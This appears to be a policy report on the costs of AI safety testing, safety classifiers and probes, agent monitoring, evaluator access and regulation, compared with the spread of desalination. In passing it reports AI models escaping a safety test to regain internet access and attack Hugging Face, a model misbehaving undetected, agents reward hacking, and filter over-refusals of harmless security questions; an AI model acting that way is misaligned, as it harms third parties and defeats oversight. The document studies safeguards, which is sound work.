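That would offset most or all of the growth in tokens if testers could use the cheapest model that reaches a given score, but they have to test the new frontier model, whatever it costs to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer.

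List prices have fallen more slowly for expensive models than for cheap ones. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the price of a token halves every 1.10 years for cheap models, 1.55 years for mid-priced ones and 3.59 years for the most expensive. The table converts these halving times into yearly price falls and combines them with the growth in tokens.

| Measure of price | Yearly fall in price | Cost per task after one year, compared with now |
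|---|---|---|
| Needed for a constant cost | 71–83% | the same |
| Most expensive models, Du | 18% | 2.8–4.8 times |
| Mid-priced models, Du | 36% | 2.2–3.8 times |
| Cheap models, Du | 47% | 1.8–3.1 times |
| Fixed level of performance, Gundlach and colleagues | 80–90% | 0.3–1.2 times |

The figure for the most expensive models applies best to frontier testing, but it is only a rough average because their prices hardly follow a steady trend. Du also sorts models partly by price, so a model that becomes much cheaper can drop into a lower group, which makes the fall in price within each group look smaller.

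Prices both rose and fell in 2026. In September, OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times as much as its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. Astra used fewer tokens, so the cost per test task rose by only about 60 percent. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic's flagship also cost $10 and $50 at the time. With Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic cut its price by a fifth, far less than the 71 percent a year that testers would need.

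The tests are also getting harder. In June, Artificial Analysis spent $3.25 per task on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship at the time. In September it spent $7.63 per task on Fable 5.1, which had the same price per token. The newer model scored 53, compared with 60 for the older one, so the firm had almost certainly switched to more difficult tests. Desalination engineers reduced the energy needed to make the same product, a cubic metre of fresh water, whereas AI testers have to keep buying longer tests.

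Testing may cost developers less than these prices suggest, because they pay only for the compute when they test their own models, while outside testers who pay the list price also pay the profit margin. Du argues that high prices for reasoning models partly reflect market power. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for such a model, while OpenAI charged $15.

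The growth in tokens is uncertain too. AISI based its 4.7-month estimate on tests with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with a budget of 50 million. If the doubling time shortened proportionally, to about 2.9 months, tokens per task would grow 7 to 17 times a year, and prices would have to fall by 86 to 94 percent to offset this growth. More efficient models would slow it. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks with fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks, with one of the largest savings in cybersecurity. AISI is also trying to use cheaper runs to predict how models would perform with large budgets, which could remove the need for many of the longest tests.

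Without such savings, the cost could rise quickly. If the full set of 71 cybersecurity tasks costs $19,000 to $154,000 today and the cost grows by a factor of 2.8 to 4.8 each year, it would reach about $0.4 million to $17 million in three years. The higher figure is about 0.3 percent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, but 12 percent of MiniMax's yearly spending.

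## Safety filters and monitors that run alongside an AI model

A safety filter adds to the cost of every request, unlike a pre-release test. In early 2025 Anthropic's filters added about 24 percent to the cost of running a model, and a year later a new design cut this to about 1 percent. Anthropic began using filters before most of that reduction, so low cost can't fully explain why it adopted them.

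### What a filter costs a company and its users

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on compute to answer its customers. A filter with an overhead of 24 percent would cost $240 million a year. With an overhead of 1 percent, it would cost $10 million, the same as the much larger testing programme in the earlier comparison with research spending.

Users also notice filters, unlike tests, because a filter can delay an answer and sometimes refuses a harmless request. Even a filter that wrongly stops only one request in 250 would turn away 400,000 requests a day at a service that receives 100 million.

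### How the 2025 filters worked and what they cost

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explanations of household chemicals but forbid help with making chemical weapons. A language model writes examples of both kinds, and engineers train the classifiers on them. One classifier reads the user's request. Another scores the answer as the main model writes it and can stop the answer partway, so users don't have to wait for a check of the whole answer.

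Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first tested a prototype filter by inviting 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's public chat service, which made it useless as a product.

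The well-known figures for overhead and for hours of human testing describe different filters. The filter with the 24 percent overhead was a later version that used a smaller model, covered only chemical weapons and faced automated attacks instead of human ones. It blocked over 95 percent of those attacks, compared with 14 percent for the main model alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

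Sharma and colleagues estimated the overhead, 23.7 percent, from token counts and prices. An average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. Anthropic's list prices at the time give almost the same result:

- The main model cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so an average exchange cost 6.7 cents.
- The classifiers' model cost $0.80 per million input tokens. Together the two classifiers read all 19,930 tokens, which cost 1.6 cents.
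- The overhead was therefore 1.6 / 6.7, or about 24 percent.

By the same calculation, classifiers as large as the main model, like the prototype's, would have added 89 percent. Nearly all of the remaining overhead came from reading the user's request a second time, after the main model had read it.

### How a two-step screen saves compute

Most requests have nothing to do with weapons, so a developer can run a cheap check on everything and a better, more expensive check only on what looks suspicious. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost as:

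total cost = cost of first check + f × cost of second check

Here f is the share of harmless requests that the first check passes on. Harmful requests are too rare to affect the total much.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried two versions. In the first version, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10 percent to a second check. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second check, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second check on all traffic. The small classifier accounted for 77 percent of this total, so making it cheaper was the best way to save more.

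The second version replaced the small classifier with a probe. While a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned from examples and adds up the results to get a danger score. The probe reuses work the main model has already done, much as an energy recovery device reuses the pressure of a desalination plant's brine. For one of Google's open models, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

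The probe used almost no compute, so nearly all the compute went to the second check. Because the probe sent only about 5.5 percent of traffic to that check, the total was about 5.5 percent of the compute needed to run the second check on everything, and about an eighth of the compute used with the small classifier as the first check.

The final system used about a fortieth of the compute of a single classifier that read every exchange in full. A newer classifier model and better software reduced compute by a factor of 3, the small first classifier by a further factor of 1.8, and the probe by a further factor of 8. The small classifier saved somewhat less than the factor of 2.3 predicted by the formula (1 / 0.43), perhaps because suspicious exchanges tend to be longer.

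A two-step screen also limits delay, because only the requests flagged by the first check wait for the second. But a harmful request that the first check misses never reaches the second. If the first check catches 98 percent of harmful requests and the second catches 95 percent of those, the system stops about 93 percent. Developers therefore set the first check to flag generously. In Anthropic's system, fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that the probe sent to the second check ended in a refusal, so users never noticed most of the probe's false alarms.

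Google DeepMind reached a similar design for requests about cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking everything with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. They combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, and made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so it is safer to conclude that the combination did about as well as Flash. By the formula, the cost reduction implies that the probe settled about 98 percent of requests by itself.

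### Whether the cheaper filter works as well

The 1 percent figure comes from Anthropic's summary of the research and applies to Claude Opus 4 traffic. The 24 percent figure applied to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost a fifth as much per token. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a filter of the same size takes a smaller share of the cost of a more expensive model. The paper compares each new filter with a rebuilt version of the old one. The final system used 3.5 percent as much compute as the rebuilt one, and 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent overhead is about 0.8 percent, close to Anthropic's figure.

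The table shows the four systems. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Compute (old filter = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious breaches | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
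| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. The drop is only about a third when compared with the rebuilt old filter, which refused 0.073 percent of requests. Both systems in the middle of the table refused fewer requests than the final one. Most of the improvement in refusals therefore came before the probe was added, and the probe mainly saved compute.

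The final system had the lowest rate of breaches, but testers found very few breaches overall. If it were no better than the old filter, testers would have found about four breaches on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by luck. The systems also protected different models, and the target questions changed between tests. The results are good evidence that the cheaper final system is no worse than the old filter, but weaker evidence that it is better.

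Refusals also affect some users much more than others. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of ordinary requests but 14 percent of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. The probe chosen for further experiments wrongly flagged 0.7 percent and 7 percent, respectively. A security engineer may therefore find a filter very annoying even if its average refusal rate is low.

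### Whether filters spread before or after their cost fell

By late 2026 at least three leading developers had described two-step filters. Anthropic uses them to screen for questions about weapons, and Google DeepMind has put its probes into the public versions of Gemini. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, OpenAI had its own version by 2025, in which a fast classifier determines whether a conversation is about biology and sends only those conversations to a second check that uses more compute. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists safeguards that block dangerous content among the company's standard protections.

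It is harder to say how common filters are elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers on 37 indicators, none of which counts filters separately. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the three highest grades, none above a C+. The reviewers named Anthropic's classifiers as a constructive attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe, which is a much harder goal than blocking questions about weapons, but they judged the industry's attempts "entirely inadequate".

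Three developers out of nine is well short of a default. Their share of traffic is probably much higher, because they handle a large part of the requests sent to frontier models. Several of the others, including DeepSeek and Mistral, publish models that anyone can download. A developer can't filter requests to a copy running on someone else's computers, so a cheaper filter wouldn't help there.

Anthropic reduced the overhead of its classifiers before and after it first adopted them. Before adoption, it cut compute by using smaller classifiers, and cut refusals from 44 percent to well under 1 percent on its chemical weapons rules. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers to block questions about weapons, because it was "unable to rule out" that the model needed stronger protection. The 40-fold saving came months later. The early classifiers would have added only about 5 percent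 to the cost of Opus 4 at list prices, so the overhead was probably already tolerable.

Anthropic researchers have described the early overhead differently. Sharma and colleagues considered the version with 24 percent overhead practical to deploy. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who included several of the same people, wrote that its overhead and refusals had limited its use. Both descriptions may be fair, since a company can accept a large overhead for its most dangerous model but not for every model.

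The first adopters also had a commercial reason to accept the cost. According to the Future of Life Institute, by 2026 companies had built models they judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. If a filter allows a company to sell a model it would otherwise hold back, even a 24 percent overhead may be worthwhile. At Google, by contrast, Kramár and colleagues chose probes specifically to avoid the expense of a second model. Most likely, companies first used filters because they were concerned about dangerous models, and falling costs then made it easier to extend filters to more models and more kinds of danger.

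### What it costs to monitor AI agents

Developers also monitor the agents they use internally, which can work for hours without a person watching. To estimate how much monitoring might add to the cost, suppose an agent running at Claude Fable 5.2's prices takes 100 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to its record, half written by the agent and half returned by its tools. The agent's output costs $2.00, reading each new token once costs $0.80, and rereading the stored record at every step costs $0.99, so the run costs $3.79 before monitoring.

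| Monitoring by a model with the same prices | Extra cost | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the finished record once | $0.80 | 21% |
| Reads the record after every step | $1.79 | 47% |

Checking after every step costs more than twice as much, but it lets the developer stop an agent before it does further damage. A monitor that costs a tenth as much would reduce the overheads to about 2 and 5 percent, though it might miss more.

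OpenAI reduces the cost by using more than two steps. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes, followed by a model that reviews suspicious activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and a response by people. If probes pass 5 percent of records to a reviewer, and the reviewer passes 2 percent of those to an investigator that costs 20 times as much, the total is 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.07 of the cost of reviewing everything. In the example above, the overhead for checking finished records would fall from 21 percent to about 1.5 percent.

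Probes can also detect misbehaviour other than dangerous answers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect, in real time, when an agent is cheating to get a high score. Such cheating is a particular problem in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

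OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports an earlier failure, in which a model trained for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that its pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole runs, new tests, and more controls for users before restoring limited access.

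## Who requires AI safety testing and who pays for it

The leading AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, and most also let outsiders run tests before release. This testing has been mostly voluntary, so developers decide how long outsiders have to test and what they may publish. New laws require developers to describe their testing publicly, but of the four main laws, only the European Union's requires them to test.

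### How many companies test their models

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute compared the latest models of nine developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published detailed tests of whether their models could help with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. xAI had tested for fewer dangers and left out AI research. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had published almost nothing about their models' dangerous abilities.

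Four of nine companies do in-depth testing, so it falls between niche and default across the industry, though it is already the default among the companies with the strongest models.

Even these companies did not run the most demanding kind of test, a trial measuring how much a model would help people do something dangerous, on their models in the index. Anthropic had run two such trials on its previous model and may have seen no need to repeat them for an update. Still, developers routinely run cheap automated tests and often skip these more expensive trials, so cost probably has some influence on what they test.

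The table shows which companies reported letting outsiders test a model before release. The first column of results comes from the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey.

| Company | Outside testers, November 2025 | Outside testers, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 organisations | 7 organisations |
| Anthropic | AISI and Apollo Research | AISI |
| Google DeepMind | yes, unnamed | 3 named organisations |
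| Meta | none mentioned | 8 organisations |
| xAI | yes, unnamed | not specified |
| Z.ai | a Chinese state institute | none |
| DeepSeek | none mentioned | none mentioned |
| Alibaba | none mentioned | none mentioned |
| Mistral | not in the survey | none mentioned |

Outside testing did not clearly spread between the two surveys. Five of eight companies reported it in 2025 and four of nine in 2026, though xAI answered only the first survey and may have continued outside testing without reporting it. Meta changed the most. None of the nine reported hiring outsiders to check whether its in-house tests were sound.

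### How long outside testers get

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a new model instead of the weeks they once had. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, with a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

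Public records show the same short testing periods. The table's examples come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled and a person spot-checked. The table includes only tests whose length was disclosed.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
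| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests, and none of these examples reached that. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported slightly more favourable figures, telling the Future of Life Institute that the longest access they gave any outsider was between two and three weeks.

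Short access periods and usage caps matter more as tests get longer. AISI's 71 cybersecurity tasks could take 17.75 billion tokens at the full token budget. Testers would have to process about 68,000 tokens a second around the clock to finish in three days, or about 7,300 a second to finish in four weeks. A tester with a usage cap may therefore have to use a smaller budget and underestimate what the model can do.

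Some tests also need expensive materials. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp to build a harder cybersecurity test from serious software flaws that nobody had published. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because governments bid for them too. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, far more than it costs to run most published tests.

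Outside testers also have limited freedom to publish. OpenAI has to approve anything they write about results obtained before release, and Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of their findings. Many OpenAI staff were using GPT-5.5 before outside testers finished testing it.

### What evaluators inside the companies may see and publish

Since October 2026, a few evaluators have worked inside the companies, where they can see much more than they could from outside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The six evaluators use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove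 sensitive information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and describe what was missing. Readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

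In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, a kind of check that no company had reported in July.

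The terms are narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested when he promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

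Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise. He quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly.

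Companies have trade secrets to protect, and evaluators who work with several developers could pass one developer's secrets to another. But the same information can be essential for judging a model's risk, according to a person quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Developers also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that insists on publishing more may not be invited back.

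### What the laws require

A law can require a developer to publish its safety policy, to test its models, or to let someone else check the tests. The table compares four laws on these points.

| Law | In force | Must publish a policy | Must test | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | yes | only as its policy promises | must report any involvement |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | yes | only as its policy promises | must report any involvement |
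| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | yes | only as its policy promises | yearly audit from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | yes, under the code | yes | outside evaluators, with exceptions |

California's law requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Companies have a reason to promise less testing, because they must carry out whatever they promise and can comply by testing little if they promise little.

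Many companies had such policies before any law required them. METR counted twelve by December 2025, nine of which set out when the company would test its models. The laws therefore mostly made an existing practice mandatory.

All three states also require developers releasing a new model to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer could truthfully answer that there were none. Illinois goes further by requiring an annual outside audit. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, which may be weak.

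The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by simulating attacks. Its code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance. Signatories must give qualified outside evaluators enough access, information, time and resources, such as compute and engineering support. They can skip outside evaluation if they have shown the model is as safe as an existing one, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a good deal because there are few qualified evaluators.

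The compute needed to comply is cheap for the companies these laws cover. By the earlier estimates, running nine public benchmarks eight times and the 71 cybersecurity tasks at full budget would cost at most about $190,000 per model. The main duties in California and New York apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and $190,000 is about 0.04 percent of that threshold. Lawyers, auditors and specialist staff would probably cost more than the compute.

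The penalties differ far more than the testing costs. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's limit is $300 million, which is much harder to treat as a business expense.

### Who pays the testers

Developers pay for most of the testing, including much of what outsiders do. OpenAI offers its outside testers payment and free use of its models, and Google DeepMind pays its outside testers for their time. Both companies say the payment never depends on the results. A tester may still want to be hired again, which is a reason to be careful about assuming it is independent.

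Some testers avoid this problem. OpenAI reports no financial ties with METR, AISI or CAISI (the American government's testing centre), apart from giving them free use of its models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months.

That is small compared with what companies now plan to spend. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. This averages at least $200 million a year from each, or 20 times the $10 million testing programme in the earlier example. Most of the money will presumably pay for people, because the published tests use too little compute to cost that much.

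Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may not welcome findings that discourage adoption. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledged, when it announced the deal, that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose the evaluators.

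### How the incidents of 2026 loosened budgets

Much of this spending followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a safety test. They regained access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They carried out over 17,000 actions in one weekend, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police.

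The accident happened during testing, so more testing alone would not have prevented it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo offers the kind of evaluation it recommends, but the timing of the problem supports its argument. Developers also need to pay to contain a model while they test it.

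OpenAI and Anthropic promised evaluators employee-like access in September, after details of the attack had become public, and Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture the same month. Australian cities similarly ordered desalination plants during a drought. But the attack doesn't explain all of the new money. METR had raised its $71 million by mid-August, so donors probably committed much of it beforehand.

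OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access. In response, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now runs frontier training without live internet access.

OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024. At that rate, leaving all of it idle for 11 days would waste about $150 million. The company probably used many of the chips for other work, and if only the share used for final training runs had stopped, the waste would be about $14 million. Even that is more than the $10 million testing programme costs for a whole year, and OpenAI's spending has risen since 2024. Companies that can accept such a pause can afford much more testing.

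### What became of OpenAI's promised fifth of its compute

An earlier promise shows why announcements are weak evidence of spending. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to lead the work and planned to use the compute over four years.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

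The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023 and excluded what it bought later. If the company's compute doubled every year, the same amount would be 2.5 percent of the total after three years. The pledge was for research, but a pledge to spend on testing particular models would have the same weakness. Unless a company publishes how it divides its compute, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept such a promise.

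### Whether competition squeezes testing out

Competition makes it expensive to delay a release. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, delaying it by three weeks for outside tests would cost about $58 million in revenue, far more than the tests themselves. A developer can avoid some of this delay by giving testers access earlier, but the testers would then be working with an unfinished model.

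Companies have also weakened promises that could put them behind their rivals. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute warned that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

But rivalry can also push companies to accept more scrutiny. When Anthropic's chief executive said in September that outside evaluators should be free to publish their main findings, OpenAI agreed within days, according to Reuters. In private negotiations, both companies then sought significant control over publication. They may have been competing for a reputation for openness while trying to limit its consequences for them.

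Governments have the most power to require tests. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Such an order costs a developer far more than a testing campaign, so companies have good reason to collect evidence that might prevent a suspension.

Business customers and insurers have a reason to demand tests too, since a bank that uses an unsafe model could lose money or face lawsuits. But they are likely to care most about errors and leaked data, and less about whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon. Insurers can also refuse to cover losses caused by AI instead of requiring tests. Demand from customers and insurers is therefore more likely to increase ordinary product testing than testing for catastrophic dangers.

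So far, competition has more clearly restricted testers' time and freedom to publish than the money available for testing. Cheaper compute would let outside testers run larger tests, but it would not give them more time before release or the right to publish their findings.

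## Where the comparison between water and AI testing holds and where it fails

No published work appears to compare AI safety testing with desalination. The closest discussion is about the "alignment tax", which *Alignment Tax* defines as the extra developer time, extra compute or lost performance involved in making an AI system safe. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* describes a standard objection to compute-heavy safety measures, which is that rivals will undercut any company that pays for them. This objection resembles the claim about desalination in treating high cost as the reason a useful technology stays rare.

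### How the water cases compare

The table lists ten of the water cases. Where no energy figure exists for a plant, the table gives a typical one for plants of that type and date. Prices marked "construction" cover only the repayment of building costs over 25 years at 5 percent interest.

| Case | Energy (kWh/m³) and price per m³ at adoption | Next cheapest source | Shock | Public buyer or mandate | Public acceptance | Outcome |
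|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, from 1953 | 8 or more; $2.50 or more in the 1980s | almost none | none; the city grew | state, with cheap fuel | no known obstacle | main supply |
| Israel, 2005 | 3–4; $0.53 | lake and wells, running low | drought from 1998 | state guaranteed purchases | no known obstacle | main household supply |
| Perth, 2006 | 3–4; A$0.61 construction | dams and groundwater, declining | lasting fall in rainfall | state utility | no known obstacle | about half of supply |
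| Melbourne, 2012 | 3–4; A$1.37 promised | reservoirs, farmers' water | drought that ended in 2009 | state contract | no known obstacle | unused for four years |
| San Diego, 2015 | 3–4; $1.73–1.92 | imported water, $0.76 | import cuts in 1991 | 30-year public contract | did not stop the plant | a tenth of supply |
| Corpus Christi, 2026 | 3–4; $1.71 construction | reservoirs and wells | five-year drought, then rain | state loan | strong local opposition | rejected twice |
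| Windhoek, 1968 (reuse) | no figures for 1968 | distant water, too expensive | drought in the 1950s | city | most residents had no vote | about a quarter of supply |
| Singapore, 2002 (reuse) | 1; no price | reservoirs, Malaysian water | dependence on Malaysia | state utility | 98 percent willing in a poll | up to 40 percent of demand, mostly industry |
| Orange County, 2008 (reuse) | about 1; $0.48 after subsidies | imported water, $0.49 | salt water entering the aquifer | public agencies, subsidies | accepted after a long campaign | water for a million people |
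| Queensland, 2008 (reuse) | about 1; A$2.26 construction | reservoirs | drought, then rain | state | strong opposition | closed; nobody drank it |

Lower cost was probably necessary for desalination to spread beyond the oil states. Mayor notes that the market for thermal plants is largely confined to the Middle East, although many other regions are dry. The reason is how much energy these plants use. By Mayor's figures, flash distillation uses heat that could generate 16 to 23 kWh of electricity per cubic metre, and its pumps take another 2.5 to 5 kWh. That is about twice the World Bank's figure, because Mayor does not account for the use of steam that has already passed through a turbine. A country without cheap fuel or a power station beside the sea would have needed the higher amount of energy.

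In the ten cases, no place started desalinating or recycling water only because the price was low. Lower cost was enough only to decide what kind of plant to build. Once a Gulf state had decided to desalinate, it needed little besides a cheaper, reliable membrane plant to stop ordering thermal ones.

In other cases, lower cost was neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption and use. Kuwait came to depend on desalination before it became much cheaper. Windhoek began drinking recycled water long before reverse osmosis became cheap, and its plant still doesn't use that process. Melbourne had efficient membranes but left them idle. In Queensland, a cheaper recycling scheme would still have faced full reservoirs and a hostile public.

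The length of the shortage is a better guide than price to which cases succeeded. A public body bought the water or financed the plant in all ten cases, so public money can't explain why some plants ran and others stood idle. But rain ended the emergency in Melbourne and Queensland and eased it in Corpus Christi, while Kuwait, Perth and Windhoek remained short of water. Israel is a partial exception, because guaranteed purchases kept its plants running after the drought.

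Ten cases chosen because they are well documented can refute the claim that cost always comes first, but they can't show how much cost matters on average. They also leave out the many cities that looked at the price and never proposed a plant.

The comparison with AI is weakest in the column for the next cheapest source. A city that rejects desalination still has to get water from somewhere, but a developer that rejects a safety test can release the model without it, which saves money at once and may never cause any harm.

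### When a company would test without a law

A simple rule describes the developer's choice of whether to run a test. Let C be the cost of the test and D its direct benefit to the company, such as finding faults that would annoy customers. Let L be the total damage from a possible accident, p how much the test lowers the accident's probability, and s the share of the damage the company would bear.

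- The company tests without a law if C < D + s × p × L.
- Society gains from the test if C < D + p × L.

A test is worth running if it costs less than society would gain from it, but a company that cares only about profit won't run it if it costs more than the company itself would gain. Suppose, for illustration, that a testing programme costs $10 million and has a direct benefit to the company of $4 million. It also lowers the probability of a $20 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $20 million on average. If the company would bear a tenth of the damage, its share of that benefit is $2 million, so it would gain $6 million in total and decline to test, although society would gain $24 million.

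The next table changes one of these invented figures at a time.

| Change | Cost to the company ($ million) | Benefit to the company ($ million) | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | no |
| Compute, 30% of the cost, becomes free | 7 | 6 | no |
| The whole cost falls by half | 5 | 6 | yes |
| Customers care more, so D rises to $9 million | 10 | 11 | yes |
| The company must pay for half of all damage | 10 | 14 | yes |
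| Skipping the test brings an expected fine of $5 million | 10 | 11 | yes |

A large enough fall in cost can therefore lead more companies to test, as the common claim about desalination implies. But in this example free compute isn't enough, and a company may start testing even if the cost doesn't fall.

The rule fits the largest developers' habit of running cheap automated tests and often skipping expensive human trials. That doesn't prove they reason this way, since they may also test because their staff are worried or they expect regulation.

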